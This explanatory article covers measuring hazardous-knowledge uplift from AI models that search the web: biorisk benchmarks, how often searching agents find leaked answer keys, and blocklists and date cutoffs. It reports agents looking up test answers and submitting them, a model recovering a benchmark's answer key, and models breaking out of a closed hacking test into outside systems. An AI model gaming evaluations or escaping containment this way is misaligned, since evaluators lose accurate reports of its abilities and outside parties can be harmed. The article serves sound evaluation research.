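# Measuring hazardous-knowledge uplift from AI models that can search the web

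## What is hazardous-knowledge uplift, and why does web search complicate measuring it?

Hazardous-knowledge uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to carry out a dangerous task, compared with the resources they would otherwise have. Companies that build large language models try to measure it before releasing a model, mostly in biology and chemistry, where a single success could harm a great many people. Testers usually ask the model hard questions and score its answers. Many current models can also search the web and open pages while they work, which can make these scores misleading in two ways. A model may score well by finding published answers to the test questions without solving anything, and it may give its user real help that the test doesn't measure.

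Some knowledge is more hazardous than other knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort it into three bands. The lowest is school-level biology, which is harmless. The middle is expert-level virology, which both legitimate researchers and weapon makers would find useful. The highest is working instructions for a weapon. Li and colleagues drew their test only from the middle band, since a public test on the top band would itself teach attackers something. Their test is therefore a proxy benchmark, which uses questions on less dangerous material to estimate a dangerous ability. Most tests in this field are also proxies.

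Uplift is a comparison, and so it needs two measurements:

uplift = success with the model − success without the model

In an early trial with GPT-4, OpenAI compared experts and students who had the model with others who had only the internet, and found mild gains that were not statistically significant. Some developers instead state uplift as a ratio, which can produce odd results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies' tests, describes a trial in which Anthropic set a fivefold gain as its threshold for serious concern when the internet-only baseline was 25%. Reaching that threshold would take a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not stated whether the scale went above 100%.

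### Why developers measure it

Developers tie their safeguards to uplift through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in their safety policies, at which they must put stronger safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not release a model at this level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", applies to models that can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or can complete the whole process without a person, and it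 requires safeguards during development as well. Epoch AI considers the corresponding novice thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind to be very similar.

That wording dates from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

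The definition's 2021 date sets the baseline as a person with a search engine and a library, since search engines and online journals existed then and ChatGPT did not. A fixed date also keeps gradual increases from being missed, because a developer who compared each new model only with the last one could record many small steps and never a large one. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected that successors to its reasoning model o3 would reach the high-risk level and could bring "novice uplift". The next month, in the safety test report *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it argued, along similar lines, that increments that look minor individually can together move a model past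 the High threshold.

The threshold therefore concerns what a person could do with a model, but most of the tests involve no human user and measure only the model's answers. OpenAI concedes that its assessments cannot definitively predict misuse and that they rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon.

### The tests that recur

Five sets of questions turn up again and again in developers' reports.

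Li and colleagues built a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The March 2024 version has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Epoch AI is more critical of the test and finds that many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

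ProtocolQA is closer to laboratory work. It belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. The question writers introduced serious errors into published laboratory protocols. Each question describes the disappointing result of following the faulty version and asks for the fix. OpenAI turned 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into an open-ended version with short written answers, which is harder and closer to what a scientist would face. The 2026 revision of LAB-Bench, called LABBench2, also has free-response tasks in more realistic contexts, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests that scientists send to AI agents.

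SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with a photograph. The respondent must diagnose it by selecting every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. SecureBio aimed for questions that nobody could answer by finding a web page, and many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. For this reason, Epoch AI considers VCT substantially more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

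OpenAI made the remaining two sets with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. To answer the tacit-knowledge questions, outsiders would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. The other set requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. A second language model marks these answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement.

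The human baselines in the table come from three sources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the people who took the tests in the most detail. The paper studies how dangerous OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss could become in the hands of malicious users.

| Test | Written by | Public? | Human baseline | Who reports the baseline |
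|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Academics and technical consultants | Yes | None in the test's design | – |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | The original questions are | 54% for the expert consensus, 42% for the median expert | OpenAI |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Described in a public paper | 22.1% for virologists with internet access, in their own sub-areas | Epoch AI |
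| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | No | 80% for the expert consensus, 63% for the 80th-percentile expert | OpenAI |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI | Described in outline only | About 20% for experts | Wallace and colleagues |

A consensus baseline is the score of the answer that most of the experts chose. It is usually higher than a typical expert's score, because experts who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the open-ended ProtocolQA. A model that scored 50% would beat more than half of them but still fall short of their consensus. OpenAI's system card gives 54% as the consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues give it as the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert.

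A test's format also affects scores. OpenAI used an earlier SecureBio set of 350 virology questions, on which people averaged 40%. Wallace and colleagues describe VCT as an updated version of that test, with a human average of 22%. Part of the drop is probably due to VCT's format, which requires respondents to find every correct statement and so leaves little room for lucky guesses.

A more basic limitation is that every baseline in the table comes from experts. The policy question is how much a novice can do with and without the model, and the table includes neither figure. Beating virologists on VCT shows that a model has knowledge a novice lacks, but not that the novice could get that knowledge out of the model, recognise the right answer and use it in a lab.

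### Closed-book runs, browsing runs and helpful-only models

In a closed-book run, the model answers only from what it learned in training, without search or other outside documents. In a browsing run, it can search the web and open pages. When OpenAI released deep research, a model that reads many web pages to write a report, it tested in both settings and described the tests in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

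Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test. The public version refuses many questions about pathogens, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, for example, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0 on the long-form biorisk questions because it declined to answer them. Developers therefore measure a model's capability by testing a helpful-only version, which is a research version trained not to refuse. Wallace and colleagues made one for gpt-oss with extra training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left general ability about the same. After further training in biology and in using a browser, the model scored above the expert baseline on the questions the released version had refused.

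Even a helpful-only score is a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI warns in both system cards that better prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

### The model's gain and the user's gain

With both kinds of run in hand it is tempting to subtract one score from the other and call the difference the uplift from search. The subtraction yields something else. Two quantities are in play:

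the model's gain from search = browsing score − closed-book score

the user's gain from the model = a person's performance with a searching agent − the same person's performance with an ordinary search engine

The model's gain is the difference between its results in two runs of a test, and the user's gain is the difference between a person's results in two situations. Only the user's gain resembles the novice threshold. Either gain can be large while the other is close to zero, as two hypothetical cases show. Figures are percentages of tasks done correctly, and gains are in percentage points.

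| | Closed-book score | Browsing score | Model's gain | Person with search engine | Person with searching agent | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: facts from well-indexed papers | 30 | 80 | 50 | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| Case B: faults in a laboratory procedure | 75 | 76 | 1 | 25 | 70 | 45 |

In Case A, the model recalls few of the facts but finds many of them by searching. A person with a search engine could find nearly as many with little more effort. A developer who looked only at the 50-point difference would wrongly conclude that search had made the model far more dangerous.

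Case B is more worrying because comparing the model's runs with and without search would miss the risk. The model learned the material in training, so search adds only one point. A person with a search engine fails three times in four, perhaps because the relevant know-how is scattered over hundreds of papers, or because the person cannot tell which of them apply. The model can identify what applies, and with its help the person's success rate nearly triples. A developer who saw only the one-point gain might correctly report that browsing made no difference, but would leave out the more important 45-point gain that the person gets from using the model.

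One more measurement would connect the user's gain to the model's gain. Suppose the person in Case B also tries the task with the model's search switched off, but keeps the ordinary search engine, and succeeds 69% of the time. Then 44 points of the user's 45-point gain come from the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and one comes from its ability to search. That one point is the human counterpart of the model's gain, and it is the relevant figure when deciding whether to add a search tool to a model already on sale. For a threshold defined relative to the tools available in 2021, all 45 points count.

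### When retrieval is both the error and the help

Many of the tests measure whether a model can reason through a problem. In the deep research card, OpenAI explains that a model with browsing can score highly by retrieving the answer, without showing that ability. OpenAI calls this contamination. The older remedy, keeping test questions out of the training data, is no longer enough once the model can open any page on the public internet.

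A model that can work out what went wrong in a harmless experiment could probably do the same for a dangerous one, which is why a harmless task can serve as a proxy benchmark. If the model instead finds an answer key online, its score is inflated and is no longer evidence that it could do the dangerous task, which has no answer key online.

Switching search off for the test leaves out part of the help a real user would get, because their model will be searching. OpenAI reports that eight members of SecureBio's AI group tried the helpful-only ChatGPT agent and found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that gain little from gathering several sources, but better on tasks that gain a lot. They judged that this ability to gather sources, which a test without search doesn't measure, would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

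Testers want to prevent search-time contamination, in which a model retrieves material derived from the test itself, such as its questions or answers. They also want to allow legitimate retrieval, in which the model finds other useful information, as a real user's model would. Some actual runs are hard to classify. OpenAI's examples come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak computer system to recover a hidden string. A model that copies the string from a published solution has plainly cheated. Other models came upon partial solutions without looking for them, or looked for the solution and found only solutions to different exercises, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

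ProtocolQA is an even harder case because its questions are published protocols with an error put in. The correct protocol is often online, and a model that finds it can compare the two texts and spot the change. Wallace and colleagues regard this as cheating and block protocol-sharing sites during the test. By the definition above, however, finding the protocol is legitimate retrieval, because it was published before the test existed. Epoch AI similarly objects that a real attacker could open the correct protocol too, which makes it unclear what the test measures. Blocking the page makes the score understate the help a user would get with any procedure that is already online, but leaving it open makes the score a poor guide to how the model would handle an unpublished procedure.

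When a test is held out, meaning its questions and answers have never been published, a model cannot find the answer key online, but it may still find an answer in an ordinary journal article. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues had experts write down protocols that they had used at the bench and that could not be found online. If an expert had started from a published protocol, several steps had to differ significantly from it. The resulting test, TroubleshootingBench, covers 52 protocols, and a high score on it is good evidence of reasoning even when the model can search. However, this design leaves hardly any questions that search would help answer. For part of its work on ChatGPT agent, SecureBio instead picked ten very hard biology questions that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, some of them with an answer in only one publication.

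## How often do searching models find the published answers to a test?

The answers to a public test are usually easier to find than a fact printed in a single paper. Researchers who checked what searching models retrieve found copies of the test or its answers for 0% to 60% of the questions, with most figures below 5%. The rate varies with the test, the search tool and the method of checking, and a high rate does not always inflate scores badly.

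### Where the answers are

Researchers often upload tests and their answers to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. Some restrict access to the files, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found open copies of two restricted tests in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

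Papers about a test often print sample questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data, prints some from the biology part of WMDP. Exam questions also circulate on flashcard sites, homework sites and forums, often with the answers.

For programming tests, the answer may be in a code repository. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found models looking up newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, also describes agents that searched a project's version history for later changes to the code. Agents can do this without web access, because the history may come with the test files.

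A model may also find the source a question is based on, such as the published protocols behind ProtocolQA. Studies differ on whether to count this as a leak, so their leak rates are hard to compare.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the precaution each one defeats. They put leaks that happen during a run in a separate category because these depend on the model, its tools and the date. A test's writers therefore can't certify it as clean for a searching model, and whoever runs it has to read the transcripts. Cutting off the network is the main protection, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a closed test of hacking ability and into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

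### Copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the first systematic count. In May and June 2025, they ran three search agents from Perplexity on three general tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, which the agents took four times.

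To check for contamination, the team logged every web address that an agent retrieved and flagged the question if an address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

This method misses answers on every other site, as well as copies of the test under another name. It can also flag a question whose answer the agent never read, because the method checks only the addresses of pages, not what the pages contain. In some logs, however, the agent clearly used a published answer. On one question from Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an open copy of the test, and submitted the copy's answer.

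On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but with only about 50 flagged questions per model, the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, aggregate accuracy was no higher on the flagged questions and, if anything, slightly lower.

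These comparisons are weak evidence because the flagged questions might have been easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by roughly 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that had not appeared in the earlier comparison.

It is easy to misread the 15% figure. It applies only to the 3% or so of questions that the check had flagged, but NIST repeats it as a fall in the models' performance without that qualification. The effect on a whole test is much smaller:

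inflation of the score = share of questions looked up × (accuracy with the answer − accuracy without it)

For Humanity's Last Exam, this gives 3.4% × 15 points, or about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even small distortions matter on a test where leading models score close together, citing the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini. Half a point would not reverse that lead. They argue more persuasively that, without checks, readers cannot tell how much of a searching model's score came from copying, and that the next test may leak far more than this one did.

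### Taking away parts of the web

Perplexity's interface lets a tester block sites, allow only certain sites, or exclude pages by date. Han and colleagues used these filters to estimate where the benefit of searching came from.

| Setting | What the agent could retrieve | Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything | Highest |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | Slightly below default |
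| Date cutoff | Pages from before the test's release | Below default, but well above no search |
| Hugging Face only | Only Hugging Face | Well below the date cutoff |
| No search | Nothing | Far below default |

Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain, so most of it came from elsewhere on the web. The remaining gain could still include contamination, because papers, blogs and mirror sites also reproduce test questions.

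The date cutoff helps separate legitimate retrieval from finding published answers. A page written before a test existed can't contain material derived from it, so any gain that remains under the cutoff should come from legitimate retrieval, and much of the gain did remain. The part that disappeared is harder to interpret, because the cutoff removes useful later pages along with copies and discussion of the test. The filter is also imperfect, because it relies on dates in each page's metadata and lets some undated pages through.

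None of the filters made much difference on GPQA. The agents could apparently answer most of its questions without searching, which would also explain why finding the dataset helped so little.

The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Han and colleagues suspected that the companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, an update could remove the limitation. The limitation does not seem to have applied to every agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists "benchmark lookup" among the threats to credible testing, and one of its examples is web-browsing agents that navigate to test datasets on Hugging Face.

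### Answers anywhere on the web

A count that covers one site will miss exam-preparation pages and forums, which matter a great deal in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for answers on any site, using six medical and scientific tests with 6,803 questions in all. They distinguish three grades of leakage:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the test or to a site that hosts such questions. The agent may not have opened the page.
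- Question-context leakage: the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage from which someone wrote it, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

The team used a different method to detect each grade. For metadata, they matched web addresses against a list of dataset hosts, exam sites and test names. For question context, they measured the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, as a fraction of the question's length. For explicit answers, they had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro judge whether the page contained both the exact question and its answer. The model had to reject similar questions with different details, and general material from which a reader could work out the answer. When people checked its verdicts on part of one test, every case it had flagged was genuine, but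 it had missed about one in six.

Most of the work used Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose searches and reasoning can be inspected. The leakage rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Test | Questions | Metadata leakage | Explicit answer leakage | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing) | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
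| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist medicine) | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets (medical licensing practice) | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Metadata leakage is common and mostly harmless. On five of the six tests, an agent that had seen a suspicious address was less likely to reach the right answer at any later step than one that had not. This is probably because an agent that is stuck on a hard question searches for longer and comes across more exam sites. The finding counts against address matching, including the version that Han and colleagues used, because seeing a suspicious address is weak evidence that the agent gained anything.

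After finding an explicit answer, the agent was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach the right answer at any given step, depending on the test, although the highest figure rests on a handful of cases. It still got some leaked questions wrong, including 6 of the 23 on MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question. One reason may be that websites list the options in a different order, which Wang and colleagues saw mislead the agent at first.

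According to Wang and colleagues, contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score on those questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 with no leakage of any grade, 20.8%. It probably overstates cheating, because the two scores cover different sets of questions and most of the questions outside the 77 had only metadata leakage. The detector found explicit answers for just three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right. If it had got them all wrong, its score would have been 22.8%, so these three leaks added at most 2 points.

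The same reasoning limits how much of the total benefit of search could have come from copying. Search raised the MedXpertQA score by 12 points, but the 17 leaked questions that the agent got right are worth only 0.7 points. Even allowing for leaks that the detector missed, most of the gain must have come from something other than copying. Leaks are a greater concern for MedMCQA, where nearly a quarter of the answers were exposed. The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the others, so the leaks probably added 2 or 3 points to the score.

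How often a model finds published answers can depend more on the agent than on the test. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents and checked the pages they had visited. Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. The rate was 9% for Step Deep Research, whose search tool favours Chinese sources, and zero for Valyu. Tongyi's rate on the full test was under 3%, but the checking methods differed, so the comparison with Gemini is rough. Gemini's high rate is consistent with the earlier finding that its agent almost never opened Hugging Face, because answers to medical exam questions appear on many other sites.

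Those 60 lookups hardly changed Gemini's score. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so it could already answer nearly all of the questions whose answers it found. A lookup rate on its own can therefore look alarming even when the lookups barely distort the score.

Valyu's clean result seems to come from its use of curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. When the researchers tried it on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed abstracts, the leakage rate jumped to 78% according to their main text, or 65 of 100 questions according to their appendix. Many of the hits were presumably the original abstracts, which predate the test. A search tool that returns no copied answer keys can still lead an agent to the source of a question.

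### A test that requires searching

Testers can run most of these tests with search switched off, but that makes little sense for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions designed to measure how well an agent finds obscure information on the web. Every BrowseComp run therefore carries some risk that the agent will find the test's published answers while searching.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its cheating detection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the new check flagged 11 problems, or 0.87% of the test, in the multi-agent run, where one copy of the model assigns work to others. It flagged three problems, or 0.24%, in the best single-agent run. Anthropic has separately reported two cases in which the model identified the test and recovered its answer key.

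There is only weak evidence that several agents working together are over three times as likely to find leaked answers as one. The three single-agent cases are only those that an earlier check had missed, so the true number may be higher. For a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported nine additional cases in the single-agent run and 11 in the multi-agent run, a much smaller gap.

Anthropic also tested whether the leaks had mattered by adding the leaking pages to its blocklist and rerunning the 11 multi-agent problems. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved five of its 11. Opus, the stronger model, depended less on the leaked answers, much as Gemini depended little on the exam sites.

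These rates, like Anthropic's results on Humanity's Last Exam, describe what got past existing defences. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had another model review the transcripts. An improved check later found three more cases among the 2,500 questions, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Perplexity's agents recorded rates of 3.4% on the same test in their default configuration. Hamin and Edelman reported a lower figure for a set of hacking exercises, with looked-up solutions in at least 0.3% of runs.

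### What carries over to hazardous-knowledge tests

Nobody appears to have published how often searching models find the answers to WMDP or LAB-Bench. The nearest measurement is in *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), which tested a biomedical model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions with and without an agent system that included web search. The model alone answered 74.6% correctly, and the agent 78.5%. Copied answers could account for some of this 3.9-point gain, but the gain also reflects everything else the agent system added, such as planning and other tools. The agent corrected nearly half of the model's mistakes, which alone would have added about 12 points, so it must also have got wrong roughly one in ten of the questions that the model had answered correctly. With so many answers changing in both directions, a small effect from copying would be undetectable.

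Some of the evidence from general tests should also apply to WMDP, because it is public, like the tests that leaked, and multiple choice, the format in which a found answer is easiest to copy. A searching agent could plausibly find some of WMDP's answers, and it would usually get those questions right.

The rates themselves are much less transferable. Medical exam questions leak because students have copied them onto study sites for years. WMDP has no student audience, so its answers are probably mostly in copies of the dataset and research papers. Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a better guide than MedMCQA, and its biology and chemistry questions are also the closest in subject. But the 2% rate for those questions comes from three cases with one agent, and Gemini's results show that another agent's rate can be very different.

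The effect of a given lookup rate on a model's score depends on how many questions the model would otherwise get wrong. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an openly available coding model, gives WMDP biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open models. Suppose a model that would score 80% without looking up answers looks up 3% of them and always uses them correctly. By the formula above, its score rises by 0.6 points, less than the report's margin of error of about 2 points either way. At MedMCQA's rate of 24%, the rise would be almost 5 points.

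WMDP scores have other problems that may be larger. *Deep Ignorance* removed 405 of the 1,273 biology questions from one version of the test because three language models could guess the answer from the options alone. The questions may also have been in a model's training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this can make models look more capable than they are. If a model has memorised the answers, looking them up adds nothing, so a browsing score close to the closed-book score does not prove that either score is free of contamination.

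None of these rates applies to held-out tests such as OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions. Answers to ProtocolQA may be especially easy to find, because its questions are altered versions of published protocols. The best available comparison is PubMedQA, which is also built from documents an agent can search. Suppose an agent found the original protocol for 65% of ProtocolQA's questions and would have answered half of those correctly without it. If it always spotted the altered step, its score would rise by more than 32 points, compared with a gap of only 12 points between the median expert and the expert consensus on this test. The real effect is likely to be smaller, since protocols are long, several versions of a protocol may be online, and an agent can open the right text and still overlook the change.

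## What does blocking answer sources catch, and what does it take away?

Testers can filter what a model's tools return, so that it can search the web without finding the answers to the test. A model usually reaches the web through two tools, one that lists search results and one that opens pages. The filter has to cover both, because a search result often includes an extract from the page that may contain the answer.

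Filters differ in how much of the web they remove. The table runs from the narrowest to the strictest.

| Filter | What still gets through | Useful material it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Single pages | Copies at other addresses, and leaks that nobody has found yet | Almost none |
| Pages containing the test's name or an answer | Copies without the name, and answers in other words | Pages that contain the same words for another reason |
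| Whole sites | Copies on any site not on the list | Everything else on those sites |
| Date cutoff | Undated or misdated pages, and source documents older than the test | All newer research |
| Fixed offline collection | Any leaks that its builders overlooked | Everything outside the collection |

Beyond these, a tester can switch search off. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, gives only closed-book results for hacking exercises.

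### A blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic printed the blocklist that it used for Humanity's Last Exam at the end of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It has 27 patterns and combines the three narrowest kinds of filter:

- Ten patterns block eight whole sites: Hugging Face, Scale AI, the test's own website, Promptfoo (which makes tools for testing language models), Qiita (a Japanese site for programmers) and three study sites.
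- Two patterns block any address that contains "last-exam" or "hle-exam".
- Fifteen patterns block single documents. Three cover the test's own paper in different formats, three cover another paper, and nine cover individual items such as a post on X, a Hacker News thread and two Medium articles.

The filter is fast because it checks only a page's address, not its contents. It removes slashes from the address, converts it to lowercase, and blocks it if it contains any of the patterns. A blog post that reprints ten of the questions gets through if its address matches none of the patterns, and so does a page whose address joins "last" and "exam" with an underscore instead of a hyphen.

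The same rule can block unrelated sites, because the pattern for Hugging Face's short address also matches any dot-com address whose name ends in "hf". Anthropic avoided this with Scale AI by requiring punctuation before the name, so the sites of unrelated companies whose names end in "scale" stay available.

Anthropic probably added the nine individual items one at a time as it found them. Filters on single pages generally grow this way because someone has to find a leak before blocking it. They protect the next run better than the current one, which is a good reason to read the transcripts too, as Anthropic did.

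The blocklist probably takes little away from the model on this test. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of search agents' gains from searching. Blocking the study sites may take away more, since they also hold lecture notes unrelated to the test.

### A blocklist for hacking exercises

Wallace and colleagues had a model draw up their list of sources to block. They were training gpt-oss to solve capture-the-flag exercises, using 264 from public competitions, and gave it a browser and a terminal. Solutions to these exercises are often online, so an unrestricted browser would have spoiled the test. It would also have spoiled the training, because a model rewarded for copying solutions learns to look for them.

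The team built the filter in four steps:

1. They had OpenAI's o3, with browsing, list every site that held a written solution or the source code for each exercise.
2. They repeated this a few times to fill gaps in the list.
3. They blocked all of those sites.
4. They also blocked any page that contained an exercise's name or its flag, the hidden string that proves a solution. They made exceptions for a few exercises whose names were generic security terms, since blocking those words would have removed a great many unrelated pages.

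The site list and the text filter cover some of each other's gaps. A solution gets through only if it is on a site that o3 left off the list and contains neither the flag nor the exercise's name.

A list like this includes only what the model that compiled it could find. Here o3 was a sensible choice because it also outscored gpt-oss on the hacking tests. A stronger model might find solutions that o3 missed, so testers would need to rebuild the list for each new generation of models.

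Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating. This is weaker evidence for the blocklist than it seems, because the agent did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and those runs did not test the blocklist.

Browsing turned up information that helped the agent make progress in 4% of runs, or roughly 15% of the runs in which it browsed. A language model classified the runs, so both the 74% and the 4% are approximate. Wallace and colleagues conclude that browsing does not seem to help with these exercises. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

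That explanation is plausible, but the filter may have contributed. Sites that publish solutions to one exercise often publish solutions to similar ones, along with tutorials on the techniques involved. The filter kept the agent from reading this material, which would be available to an attacker. The 4% figure therefore measures browsing without many of the most relevant sites, and only a run with those sites available would show how much they matter. The figure is also weak evidence about biology, where the same team relied on browsing to raise scores.

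### When the answer is not a unique string

Blocking pages that contain the answer suits hacking exercises because a flag is an invented string that is unlikely to appear anywhere except in a solution. Answers to biology questions are rarely so distinctive.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *BrowseComp-Plus* when they marked which web pages contained the answers to questions from BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information online. For example, a question might ask how many papers an author had published, and the author's home page may list all seven without containing the figure 7. Other pages gave a date in a different format or paraphrased the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore had people judge whether a page contained the answer, instead of matching text.

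A filter that blocked every page containing "7" would remove a large part of the web but leave the author's home page open. When the answer is more distinctive, blocking pages that contain it can make the question impossible, because on a test like BrowseComp the page with the answer is often the one the agent is supposed to find.

A text filter can catch copies of ProtocolQA and discussions of it, but it can do almost nothing to block the original protocols that the questions are based on. Suppose the answer to a question is that one step used the wrong temperature. The original protocol gives only the right temperature, so a filter that looks for the answer's wording would miss it. Filtering by the test's name would miss it too, because the protocol was online before the test existed.

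### Date cutoffs

A date cutoff at the test's release, like the one Han and colleagues used, needs no list of sites. It can miss undated pages and old pages that somebody has since edited to include the questions.

Unlike site blocks, date cutoffs leave older source documents available. FutureHouse released ProtocolQA in 2024 and drew on older protocols, so a 2024 cutoff would keep all of those protocols available while removing the test's answers and later discussion of it. A cutoff therefore comes closer than any blocklist to preventing search-time contamination while allowing legitimate retrieval. However, it fails as a way to test whether the model can diagnose a fault without seeing the correct text.

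A date cutoff also blocks more research every year. WMDP dates from March 2024, so a model tested on it in October 2026, with search limited to pages older than the benchmark, loses access to two and a half years of research. This hardly matters for textbook facts. For a fast-moving laboratory method, the model may miss the best available guide, which a real user's model would find.

### A fixed collection of documents

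Testers can avoid the live web by giving the model a search engine that covers only a stored set of documents. Everyone who uses the set then tests on the same material, and its builders can check it for leaked answers once, before the first run, instead of after every run.

To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had to find supporting web pages for the questions in the original BrowseComp, which has answers but no list of sources. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages and marked the passages that supported each clue. If the evidence was insufficient, the students searched for at least 20 more minutes before giving up on a question.

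To make the search realistic, the team added distractors, which are pages that look relevant but are not. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google, and kept up to 100 results for each. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents. On average, a question has about six documents with supporting evidence and 76 distractors.

The process cut the test by about a third, from 1,266 questions to 830. For 124 questions, o3 supplied no usable evidence. Another 137 depended on at least one page that the team could not download, and 175 failed the human check. O3 or a student could find evidence for each remaining question, so these questions may be somewhat easier than those removed.

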